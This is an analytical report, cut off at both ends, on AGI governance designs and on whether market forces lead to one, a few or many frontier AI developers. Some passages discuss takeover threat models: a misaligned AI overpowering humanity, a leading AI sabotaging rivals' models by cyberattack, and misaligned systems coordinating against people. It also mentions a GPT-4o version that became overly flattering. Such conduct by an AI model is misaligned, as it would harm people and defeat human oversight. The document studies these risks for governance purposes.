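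Hadshar and Davidson think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one a country chooses. They suggest a compromise in which a central project does only the pretraining and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Customers would have a choice of products, but there would be only one frontier developer, and any problems it missed would be present in every product.

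### MacAskill's international project

A project run by several governments might be harder for any one of them to abuse. William MacAskill sets out a detailed design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases it on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded to build and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that Intelsat is a better model for an AGI project than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the physics laboratory, because AGI's main uses will probably be commercial rather than military or scientific.

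The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, and the project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

| Part of the design | What it is meant to do |
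|---|---|
| The United States has 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions | Persuade the United States to join, and keep decisions quick |
| Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders | Stop the United States from setting the AI's goals or releasing it alone |
| Half the computing is outside the United States, and all founders have access to kill switches | Stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists |
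| Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds must agree to unlock them | Stop one government from running off with the model |
| Countries outside the project that stop training frontier models get cheap access and a share of the profits | Give them less reason to race, steal the weights or attack |

The rule about founders may matter more than the rule about votes. Countries and companies that join later can buy 23% of the shares, but companies' shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States' 52% of the shares would give it about 68% of the votes, which is more than two-thirds. It would then need support from only five of the other eight founders. The other safeguards also have weak points. A kill switch that any founder could use alone would let each of them blackmail the rest. Encryption protects stored weights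 well, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model, so whoever controls a working data centre might still be able to obtain them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that these details could matter so much because, if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might be able to disarm every army and block every competitor. Its governing board would then be a world government in practice. A private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government could take it over first. A national project has no government above it, so its partners have to restrain it. The paper also favours a temporary arrangement with fixed voting shares, because if votes depended on population, a country could gain power by creating large numbers of digital citizens.

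MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The project would also speed up AI at first, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The aim is to gain a lead big enough that the project could slow down later and still stay ahead. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive sooner in exchange for more control over the final steps.

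### Five systems with a 10% risk each

How the number of developers affects the risk of a misaligned system depends on what one such system could do. Suppose every AGI has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. With one system, the risk is 10%. With five independent systems, the chance that all five are safe is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one is misaligned is 41%. But the chance that a majority are misaligned is

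10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five systems are misaligned. If one misaligned system could overpower the other four and all of humanity, five systems would be about four times as dangerous as one. If a majority of safe systems could contain the misaligned ones, five would be about eleven times safer than one. Even if any two misaligned systems could together overpower the rest, the risk would be 8.1%, slightly less than with one system.

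Racing might make each system riskier, but it would not necessarily cancel out the benefit of having several. If a catastrophe requires a majority of the systems to be misaligned, each of the five could have almost a 25% risk of misalignment before the overall risk reached 10%. If one misaligned system is enough, each would need a risk of about 2.1% or less for five to be as safe as one. A society that thinks one rogue system could defeat everyone else therefore has good reason to want very few developers, even if the extra ones are careful.

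Shared flaws invalidate much of this calculation. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, and their developers train them in similar ways, so they might also be misaligned together. Suppose a flaw in a common training method has a 5% chance of making all five systems misaligned. Otherwise, each is misaligned independently with a probability of about 5.3%, which keeps each system's total risk at 10%.

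| Number of systems | At least one is misaligned | A majority are misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Five, with independent flaws | 41% | 0.9% |
| Five, with half of each system's risk shared | 27.5% | 5.1% |
| Five, with identical flaws | 10% | 10% |

When half the risk is shared, a misaligned majority is about six times as likely as it would be if the systems' flaws were independent. Five systems are still safer than one if a majority is needed, but only about twice as safe. If the flaws are identical, the extra systems add no protection.

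Counting systems equally also assumes that they are equally powerful. If one developer's AI could defeat the other four together, the danger would depend almost entirely on that system, however safe the rest were. The systems might also cooperate against people. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) notes that AI agents can communicate at very high bandwidth and may be copies of a single base model, so misaligned systems could coordinate far more easily than human conspirators do.

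The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam wants many competing AI systems. In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he said that several closed developers carry "way less risk" than one, and that developers should use each other's AIs to check their own. But he would reconsider if he thought one AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. His position therefore depends on the 0.9% being the relevant figure rather than the 41%.

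In a separate essay, Naam puts the burden of proof on people who want central control. He argues that more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. A reader replied that a diversity of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would not make the world safer. Naam's historical evidence is strong on dictatorship but weaker on machines that might overpower their owners, since no earlier technology could do that.

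### When does a small lead become permanent?

In a January 2026 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered how the first AGI might dominate all the others. The most discussed route is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which does the same. This would turn a small lead into a decisive one only if capability doubled in much less time than the nearest rival took to catch up.

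If capability doubles every d months and the nearest rival is g months behind, the leader is 2^(g/d) times as capable as that rival. With a three-month gap and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader is 1.8 times as capable. With the same gap, it is 8 times as capable if capability doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

That ratio stays constant if both sides keep improving at the same rate, and it shrinks if each improvement makes the next one harder. If capability grows with the square of the time since self-improvement began, a leader with a three-month head start is four times as capable as its rival six months after the leader begins, but only 1.3 times as capable after two years.

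Millidge is inclined to doubt the fastest scenarios. Training a new model seemed to take three to six months, which leaves time for only a few rounds of improvement in a close race. Chips, power plants and data centres take months or years to build, however clever the AI is. But an AI system might learn new skills without full retraining, or improve the ordinary software around its model, and both could happen much faster.

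The leader would then have to use its advantage before its rivals caught up. Millidge considers a cyberattack the quickest way, since an AI that got into a rival laboratory's computers could delete that laboratory's models or quietly introduce errors. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take longer than the few months available.

The other developers could also combine against the leader, as players of strategy games often do. If four equally capable rivals are three months behind and their capabilities simply add up, the leader has to be more than four times as capable as each of them to outmatch all four, which means its capability must double in less than six weeks. But the rivals might fail to cooperate in time, or the leader might make a deal with one of them.

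A close race worries people who fear misaligned AI, because it leaves little time for safety, but it reassures those who fear that one developer will dominate, because it keeps the leader's advantage small. Millidge argues that good computer security also has mixed effects, since it would stop a misaligned AI from sabotaging its rivals but would also stop a safe AI from disabling a dangerous one.

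A world with many AI systems would at least give developers more than one chance to get alignment right, because they could learn from the first system's faults when building the next. Millidge mainly worries that the systems in such a world might not stay safe. A system that uses part of its resources to help people could gradually lose out to one that uses everything for its own growth. The five-system calculation leaves out this danger because it covers only how the systems start out.

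### AI that does AI research

AI is doing a growing share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The research group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the models of a developer three months behind the leader could complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader's.

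That is a much smaller advantage than the scenarios of sudden domination require. But the length of the tasks an AI can do is only a rough guide to how much power it could gain, and the gap between companies' unreleased models may be larger than the gap between their released ones.

Other evidence from the autumn is harder to reconcile with Millidge's view that the returns to AI research are diminishing. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that the rate at which the company's base models improve at predicting text has been about seven times higher since early 2026 than it was from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws imply a slowdown. Google DeepMind, however, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. A month later its chief, Koray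 Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The leading developers all seem to be automating their research at the same time, which favours several strong competitors over one. But if the doubling time fell from months to weeks, a gap between them that hardly matters today could become decisive before governments could react. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

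### Using a lead to pause

Some people hope that the leading developer will use its advantage to make AI safe. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes one version, "Plan C", which the blogger Scott Alexander wants to keep available. Companies that take alignment seriously would build as large a lead as they could. When superintelligence became dangerous, they would agree to pause, work only on safety, and release their system just before less careful rivals caught up. Plan C is not Alexander's first choice; Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that he still supports campaigning for a global pause.

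Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that anyone who believes they are the good side could justify the same plan. If several laboratories adopted it, each could see the others' progress as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). That would cause the kind of race the plan was meant to win. A three-month lead also allows at most three months of safety work, which might not be enough.

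Buterin is open to some forms of joint control. Much like MacAskill, he suggests physically splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no organisation holds the complete set. They disagree mainly about what should happen to everyone else. MacAskill would stop other frontier training, while Buterin wants to spread defensive AI tools widely and sympathises with developers who publish their weights.

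Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, sees no good way for either one laboratory or several to manage superintelligence, and knows of no better plan than to hold off on building it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that merging all the leading companies and pausing development would be desirable but is unrealistic, partly because their chief executives would never agree. It argues that without a pause, a new public laboratory would only be one more developer, lagging behind the others.

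Its alternative is a treaty that bans the most dangerous kinds of development, enforced by inspectors and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for some form of international oversight. The companies would stay separate, and inspectors could reduce the pressure to race by assuring each developer that the others were keeping to the same limits. But to be effective, the inspectors would need the power to stop a training run anywhere in the world, and governments would have to prevent them from using it to favour one developer over another.

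## Does the market lead to one developer, a few or many?

The number of frontier developers will depend mostly on what a model costs to build and what customers will pay for it, unless governments merge the developers or restrain them by treaty. Models are expensive to build but cheap to run for each use, which favours large firms. In 2023 some economists thought this might leave a single dominant developer. A handful now looks more likely, but they rely on many of the same suppliers, and sometimes on each other.

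### The cost condition for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts that two separate firms would produce, and add up to Q.

Suppose a developer pays F to train a model and c for each answer the model gives. One firm that supplies Q answers spends F + cQ. Two firms that supply Q answers between them must each train a model, so together they spend 2F + cQ, however they divide the customers. The condition therefore holds for any product with a fixed cost and a constant cost per use, even if the fixed cost is trivial.

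The answer depends on the size of the duplicated cost. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib argue that this cost is small compared with the market. They suggest that training GPT-5 may have cost OpenAI about $1 billion and answering ChatGPT's users about $5 billion, while the company expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those figures, a second developer would raise the total cost from $6 billion to $7 billion, or by 17%.

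Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 look very different. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute, most of it on research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That leaves about $6.5 billion for research. If a second company with the same research budget took half of Anthropic's customers, the combined bill would rise from $8.9 billion to $15.4 billion, or by 73%. (Kahn gives a higher figure for research, $9.7 billion, which does not fit Downing's total but would make the duplication costlier still.)

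Much of that research is for future models, and a company growing as fast as Anthropic spends ahead of its revenue, so the proportion may fall. But at the frontier, the fixed cost is no longer small compared with the cost of running the models.

The cost per use may not be constant either. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once it reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. AI developers reach capacity too. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had to rent compute at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A rival could then serve some customers more cheaply than Anthropic if it had spare chips of its own, but not if it had to rent from the same cloud companies.

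### How Korinek and Vipra revised their forecast

Vipra and Korinek (2023) made the best-known economic argument for concentration in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. Besides the high fixed cost and low running cost, they pointed out that one model can do many jobs, so a company that has built one for programmers can also sell it to lawyers and travel agents at little extra cost. Early leaders had also secured scarce researchers, data and chips. They thought the market might end up with one or a few leading developers, which governments might have to regulate like public utilities.

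When they wrote, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which both sold it, received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of that year. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. Going by the scores, people would prefer the best model's answer to the second-best's only 52% of the time, and to the fifth-best's 57%.

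In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Korinek and Vipra took account of the new competitors. They still saw a strong tendency towards concentration, but they now thought the outcome depended on whether training costs rose faster than the market grew. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. Korinek and Vipra could not say which would happen faster.

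They also explained why fierce competition might not last. Many observers thought in 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. If customers see no difference between two products, each firm undercuts the other until the price equals the running cost, and neither recovers what it spent on training. Investors may tolerate this for a while because they hope to own the survivor. Many digital platform markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before one or a few firms were left with large profits, so a price war is weak evidence that a market will stay competitive.

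### How many developers can a market support?

A price war is an extreme case. AI developers have to reserve chips and data centres years ahead, which limits how much each can sell and therefore how much it can gain by undercutting its rivals. Economists often model such a market by assuming that firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts until customers buy all of it.

Suppose the price is a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold, and each unit costs c to supply. With n identical firms, each earns most by selling (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units, and the price then exceeds the running cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

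S/(n + 1)², where S = (a − c)²/b.

S measures the size of the market, and it doubles if the number of customers doubles. Firms keep entering as long as this profit covers the fixed cost F, so entry stops at

n = √(S/F) − 1,

rounded down to a whole number. If S is 100 and F is 4, four firms survive. Each earns 100/25 = 4, which just pays for its model. With a fifth, each would earn only about 2.8, and all five would lose money. For the market to support only one firm, the fixed cost would have to be above 11.1, a ninth of S.

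Four developers survive in this example even though one could supply the same amount for less. The next table shows how the number of developers affects customers and the whole economy. The customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Developers | Profit of each, after fixed cost | Customers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 12.5 | 33.5 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 22.2 | 36.4 |
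| 3 | 2.3 | 28.1 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 32 | 32 |

Customers do best with four developers, because competition lowers the price. The total gain is highest with two, because each extra developer spends 4 units on a model and takes much of its business from the others. The table leaves out protection against outages, variety of viewpoints and the danger of a race. A society that chose four developers for resilience would give up 4.4 units compared with having two, or about 12% of the total gain.

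### When spending grows with the market

If the market grows fourfold, to S = 400, and the fixed cost stays at 4, the number of firms rises from four to nine. But if the fixed cost also grows fourfold, to 16, the number stays at four.

The economist John Sutton showed why some industries often have only a few companies. When a company can win customers by spending more on quality, a bigger market makes each improvement worth more, so every company spends more. The extra revenue from growth then funds more expensive product development instead of supporting more competitors. This happens only if enough customers will switch to a better product.

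AI fits this description fairly well. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. More recently, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, while its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Without $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, expenses would have risen by about 46%, nearly as fast as revenue. These expenses include the cost of serving customers, and one quarter at one company can't establish a trend.

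*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies sales through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can reach hundreds of models. Between January and December 2025, the number of organisations whose models had appeared there rose from 43 to 85. Nearly all the newcomers published their weights. The number that keep their weights private, as the leading American companies do, stayed at ten from April onwards. These counts are cumulative, so they would not show whether any organisations had left.

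Whether customers will pay for the best model depends on the job. Demirer and colleagues compared models by an index of benchmark scores. The models people used for programming averaged 0.51 and those they used for translation averaged 0.32, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Even at the 90th percentile of use, the score was only about 0.6. Developers can therefore spend heavily to compete on quality for programmers while many developers can still enter a market for cheaper models.

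### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib wrote partly in reply to legal scholars who want governments to act now, for example by regulating AI companies' prices or financing competitors. Their main argument is about fast followers, developers that reach a given capability some months after the leader at much lower cost. Training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost OpenAI more than $100 million. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research that preceded the training run. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out such research too, and that others can now repeat DeepSeek's run without redoing the research.

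They give two reasons to expect that following the leader will stay cheap. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. Performance also improves slowly as compute increases, so a developer with much less compute can build a model that is nearly as good. For example, if a model's error rate were proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error rate only 12% higher, because 10^0.05 is about 1.12.

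The first reason gives a follower only a modest saving in six months. If costs halve every eight months, a follower six months behind still pays 59% of what the leader paid. At that rate, a twentyfold fall, like the one from GPT-4 to V3, would take almost three years, but DeepSeek needed only about 21 months. A developer that stays six months behind at a small fraction of the leader's cost therefore has to save in other ways. It can settle for a slightly weaker model, or it can copy published methods or distil a stronger model, both of which depend on another developer having gone first.

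A follower can still hold down the leader's price. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If a follower charges $1 per million tokens and a customer thinks the leader's better answers are worth $9 more, the leader can charge that customer up to $10. When the follower improves, that maximum falls unless the leader improves too. The follower doesn't have to reach the frontier to have this effect, so prices can be low even with very few frontier developers.

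Followers could even reduce the number of frontier developers. If followers took half the market in the earlier example, S would fall from 100 to 50 for the frontier developers, and the market could support two of them instead of four. Users would have more models to choose from and would pay less, but fewer organisations could afford the next advance.

A lead of six months may be enough to pay for that advance. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded the cost of serving its customers by $13.9 billion, about twice what it spent on research computing, although the difference also had to cover salaries and other expenses. Goldstein and Salib think such temporary profits are useful. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they can't profit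 from it. About four leading companies, with followers close behind, might be near the ideal. Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045 also has four, so they argue against monopoly without predicting that there will be many frontier developers.

### Do more users make a better model?

The second way a monopoly could form is through data. A popular product collects more conversations, its developer trains on them, and the improved product attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib reply that developers now make most of their progress with reinforcement learning, on problems in subjects such as mathematics where software can check the answers. This training requires good problems and reliable checks, but hardly any user conversations.

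Relying too much on users' approval can even make a model worse. OpenAI found in 2025 that a version of GPT-4o had become too flattering, which Goldstein and Salib attribute to training on users' preferences. Korinek and Vipra had already judged that user data was not the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the benefit of each additional batch of data falls fast enough.

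Records of how people use a product still have some value. The Cursor team, for instance, trained Composer 2 on tasks that imitated real sessions in its coding tool. Reinforcement learning also costs money, because engineers have to build the practice problems and the model may need many attempts at each. Reinforcement learning therefore makes an early lead in users matter less, but it adds to the fixed cost, which was the stronger reason to expect concentration.

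Leading developers may gain a more important advantage from using their own models to speed up their research. Korinek and Vipra warned that this could turn a small lead into a large one, which would invalidate any forecast based only on costs and demand.

### Turnover and prices

The leading developer on OpenRouter changed often in 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use at some point in the year. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them existed in February. The largest developer's share stayed between about 25% and 50%, so no developer came close to a monopoly.

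Individual uses were more concentrated. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Many categories, including programming, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, as a market split equally between two or three firms would. Translation scored almost 8,000. So people who do one kind of work may rely mainly on one developer even when the overall market has several strong ones.

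Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of what it had been two years before. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reports a smaller fall. Its broader index, which adjusts the prices of language models for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year. The two figures differ so much largely because Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest way to get one fixed level of ability, which was modest by then. The OECD also warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so a company's total bill can rise while the price of each token falls.

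Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores. More than 20 companies sold access to some of them and often changed their prices. Most closed models kept the same price from launch until their developer replaced them, usually with a better model at a similar price.

Open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from 25% to 45% by August 2025 but fell back to 25% by December, despite the tenfold difference in price. Such a difference would be unlikely to last if benchmark scores captured everything customers care about. Demirer and colleagues suggest that benchmarks miss real differences in ability, or that customers worry about privacy, reputation and support. Either way, followers put less pressure on the leaders in 2025 than one would expect from their prices and scores.

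Anthropic's latest results show a sign of stronger pressure from competition. The company said that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue grew by $5.4 billion instead of about $6 billion, so competition has so far reduced its growth by only about a tenth.

### Customers try several models and mostly use one

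Multi-homing, or using several suppliers at once, makes it easier for a new developer to find customers, because a company can try the newcomer without dropping its current suppliers. Demirer and colleagues found in records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms that used several models gave more than 90% of their work to one, and the researchers conclude that firms were mainly experimenting.

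These figures count models, not developers. Most of the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm that used two of them would count as multi-homing even if it depended on one company. But a firm that bought Claude from Amazon and GPT-4o from Microsoft would appear to use only one model. The data therefore can't show how many firms had two independent suppliers.

Customers also seem more loyal to developers than the rapid turnover of models suggests. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rivals such as GPT-4o fell little. Grok Code Fast 1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained many users without immediately reducing use of other models. Newcomers may find it easier to win new work than to take existing work from a rival.

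Even so, a second model that handles only a few per cent of a company's work can serve as a ready backup. Korinek and Vipra note that flat monthly subscriptions discourage individuals from keeping a second service, and suggest that intermediaries could sell access to several models for a single fee.

### Commitments that only large companies can make

Anthropic's finances show how expensive it now is to stay at the frontier. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. Its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Excluding share-based pay and donation charges, the company still made a profit of 15% of revenue.

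The greater risk is that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. In June it had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, and many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. If demand grew more slowly than Anthropic expected, it would still owe much of the $895 billion.

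Investors have been willing to take this risk. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $62.5 billion before fees. An entrant with a clever idea but without access to that kind of money could build a good model but would struggle to keep up with several generations of better ones.

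Large technology companies can fund AI development more easily because they have income from other businesses. The five largest in the United States made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Not all of this is for AI models, and their data centres also earn money from customers who don't train models. If investors lost confidence in AI, companies with other sources of profit would probably last longer than those that sell little besides AI.

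Goldstein and Salib are right that wealth did not guarantee success in the past. In 2017 Google had the money and computing power, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. But they did so when a leading model cost millions of dollars to train, and much of their money came from big technology companies.

### Suppliers who are also rivals and investors

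Developers compete for customers, but many buy chips and computing power from the same companies. Nvidia supplied about 90% of the market for AI chips in 2023, and the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had 74% of the global cloud market. A shortage or price rise at one of these suppliers could affect several developers at once.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic's complicated ties to all three cloud companies, which rent it data centres, own part of it, buy its models and sell models of their own. Anthropic told investors that these companies might serve their own needs first when compute is scarce, and could learn about its plans from its orders. Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic, with a limit of 15%, and in April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion more (Fortune, 2026).

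Another rival, SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI makes Grok, became a major supplier in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5 billion for compute through 2029. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* that AI drove SpaceX's first profit as a public company. A company whose own model falls behind can therefore still earn money by renting its chips to a competitor.

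Such deals can preserve competition or undermine it. OpenAI and Anthropic might not have reached the frontier without money and data centres from larger companies. But Korinek and Vipra warned that a cloud company with an exclusive contract could deprive a developer of compute once the cloud company had its own competing model. Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's only cloud provider at the time and was also building models. A cloud company that owns part of the developer would reduce the value of its stake by doing this, but it might gain more from having one fewer competitor.

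To spread its risk, Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, using software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, so no single supplier could easily shut it down. It also plans to lease its own data centres through partners, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Few developers could afford to do the same, and using chips from several designers would not protect Anthropic from a disruption to chipmaking in Taiwan.

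### Mergers and quiet exits

A developer can leave the frontier without going bankrupt. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these "acquisitions-by-proxy", because the buyer gets the people and technology without formally buying the company, and think the rising cost of leading models was an important reason for all three.

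Most of the changes in 2025 and 2026 combined AI businesses into larger groups. SpaceX now owns both xAI and Cursor. Buying Cursor gave a company with its own models control of a tool that programmers use to choose among several models, though it did not remove an independent frontier developer. Apple is still in AI, but it agreed to base its new models on Google's even though it could afford to attempt a frontier model by itself. Choices like Apple's reduce the number of independent developers without any merger for a regulator to review.

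In the entry model, a merger does little lasting harm. If four firms become three, each earns 6.25 instead of 4, and a new firm can enter and just cover its costs. Entry is much slower in practice, because a new firm has to assemble researchers, chips and data centres. In 2024, xAI showed that entry was possible with enough money by reaching third place on the leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, though this would cost far more now.

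### What competition authorities have done

Regulators started early because many of them believed they had acted too late against the big digital platforms. The US Federal Trade Commission published an assessment of competition in generative AI in June 2023. In January 2024 it asked for information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The Department of Justice investigated Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps customers use their chips more efficiently. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed principles for the market, and the European Commission examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In July 2024 the American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement about control of key inputs and about partnerships between AI companies.

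These steps produced information and warnings, and they may have made large companies more cautious about outright takeovers. But they did not end the partnerships, as Google's further commitment to Anthropic in 2026 shows.

The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, even though leadership in models has been changing every few months. It is most concerned about chips, cloud services and companies that operate at several levels of the industry. It wants governments to make data, compute and skills easier to obtain, make systems work together so that customers can switch providers more easily, monitor the market continuously, and examine partnerships as well as mergers. It also wants competition authorities to cooperate across borders and with energy regulators, because access to electricity can now determine which companies can expand.

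Korinek and Vipra would go further in some respects. They suggest common standards for connecting software to models, stronger powers to block acquisitions before they happen, and rules against favouring some customers over others. They also accept that if AI became dangerous enough, governments might have to put safety ahead of competition.

Goldstein and Salib would leave the developers alone for now. They object most strongly to treating developers as utilities, which would mean that the government accepts a monopoly and controls its prices and quality. They argue that nobody can predict which research approach will succeed, so society learns more by letting several companies try different ones. They are also sceptical of public funding for new developers, because private investors already supply so much money.

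These measures would affect the number of developers in different ways. Easier switching would help a new developer win customers who stay with established companies out of habit. Cheaper compute might help less than its supporters hope. If developers compete by outspending each other, they would probably use the savings to train larger models, and a newcomer would be no closer to catching up. Scrutiny of mergers and exclusive contracts can stop a supplier from buying an existing frontier developer or cutting it off, but it can't create a new one.

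## How does rivalry between the United States and China affect the number of developers?

A government that refuses to depend on a rival country's AI may pay for a domestic developer even when foreign models are better and cheaper. Rivalry between the United States and China therefore makes at least two groups of developers likely. Its effect on the number of developers within each group is harder to predict.

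### Why neither government will depend on the other's models

In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), published months before ChatGPT appeared, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt described the fear of depending on a rival's technology. A country that runs its industry on a foreign platform depends on foreign regulators for access and updates, and a rival could gain leverage in a crisis by threatening to withdraw the service. Schmidt was writing about online platforms in general, and he called this danger hypothetical.

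In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can cut off access to an AI model. Anthropic had delayed the release of its Claude Mythos model in April so that the government and selected companies could prepare for its hacking abilities, and in June it released a version with built-in safeguards. Days later, according to the consultancy BCG, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer. Any ministry or factory abroad that relied on the model would have lost access immediately.

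American officials have a similar reason to avoid Chinese models, and they also have to consider that Chinese developers must obey Chinese law. That law already affects what the models will discuss, so an American commander could not be sure how one would behave in a conflict over Taiwan.

A domestic developer can be worth funding as a backup even if it never makes a profit. Suppose officials in Beijing see a 5% chance each year that Washington will cut China off from American models, and think that losing them would cost China $500 billion if its economy relied on them. The expected loss is $25 billion a year. Anthropic spent roughly $6.5 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, so a developer with a similar budget would need about $13 billion a year for computing, plus salaries. The probability and the damage are invented, but the government of a large economy could reach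 the same conclusion even if it thought a cutoff was unlikely.

This reasoning justifies only one developer on each side. It also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side's developer will stay at the frontier, since an army might prefer a domestic model that is a year out of date to a foreign one that an enemy can switch off.

### Barriers between the two markets

Under China's 2023 rules, a company that offers generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment, register the service with the Cyberspace Administration, and follow rules on content. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. China also blocks ChatGPT. Apple relies on American partners in other countries but works with Alibaba in China.

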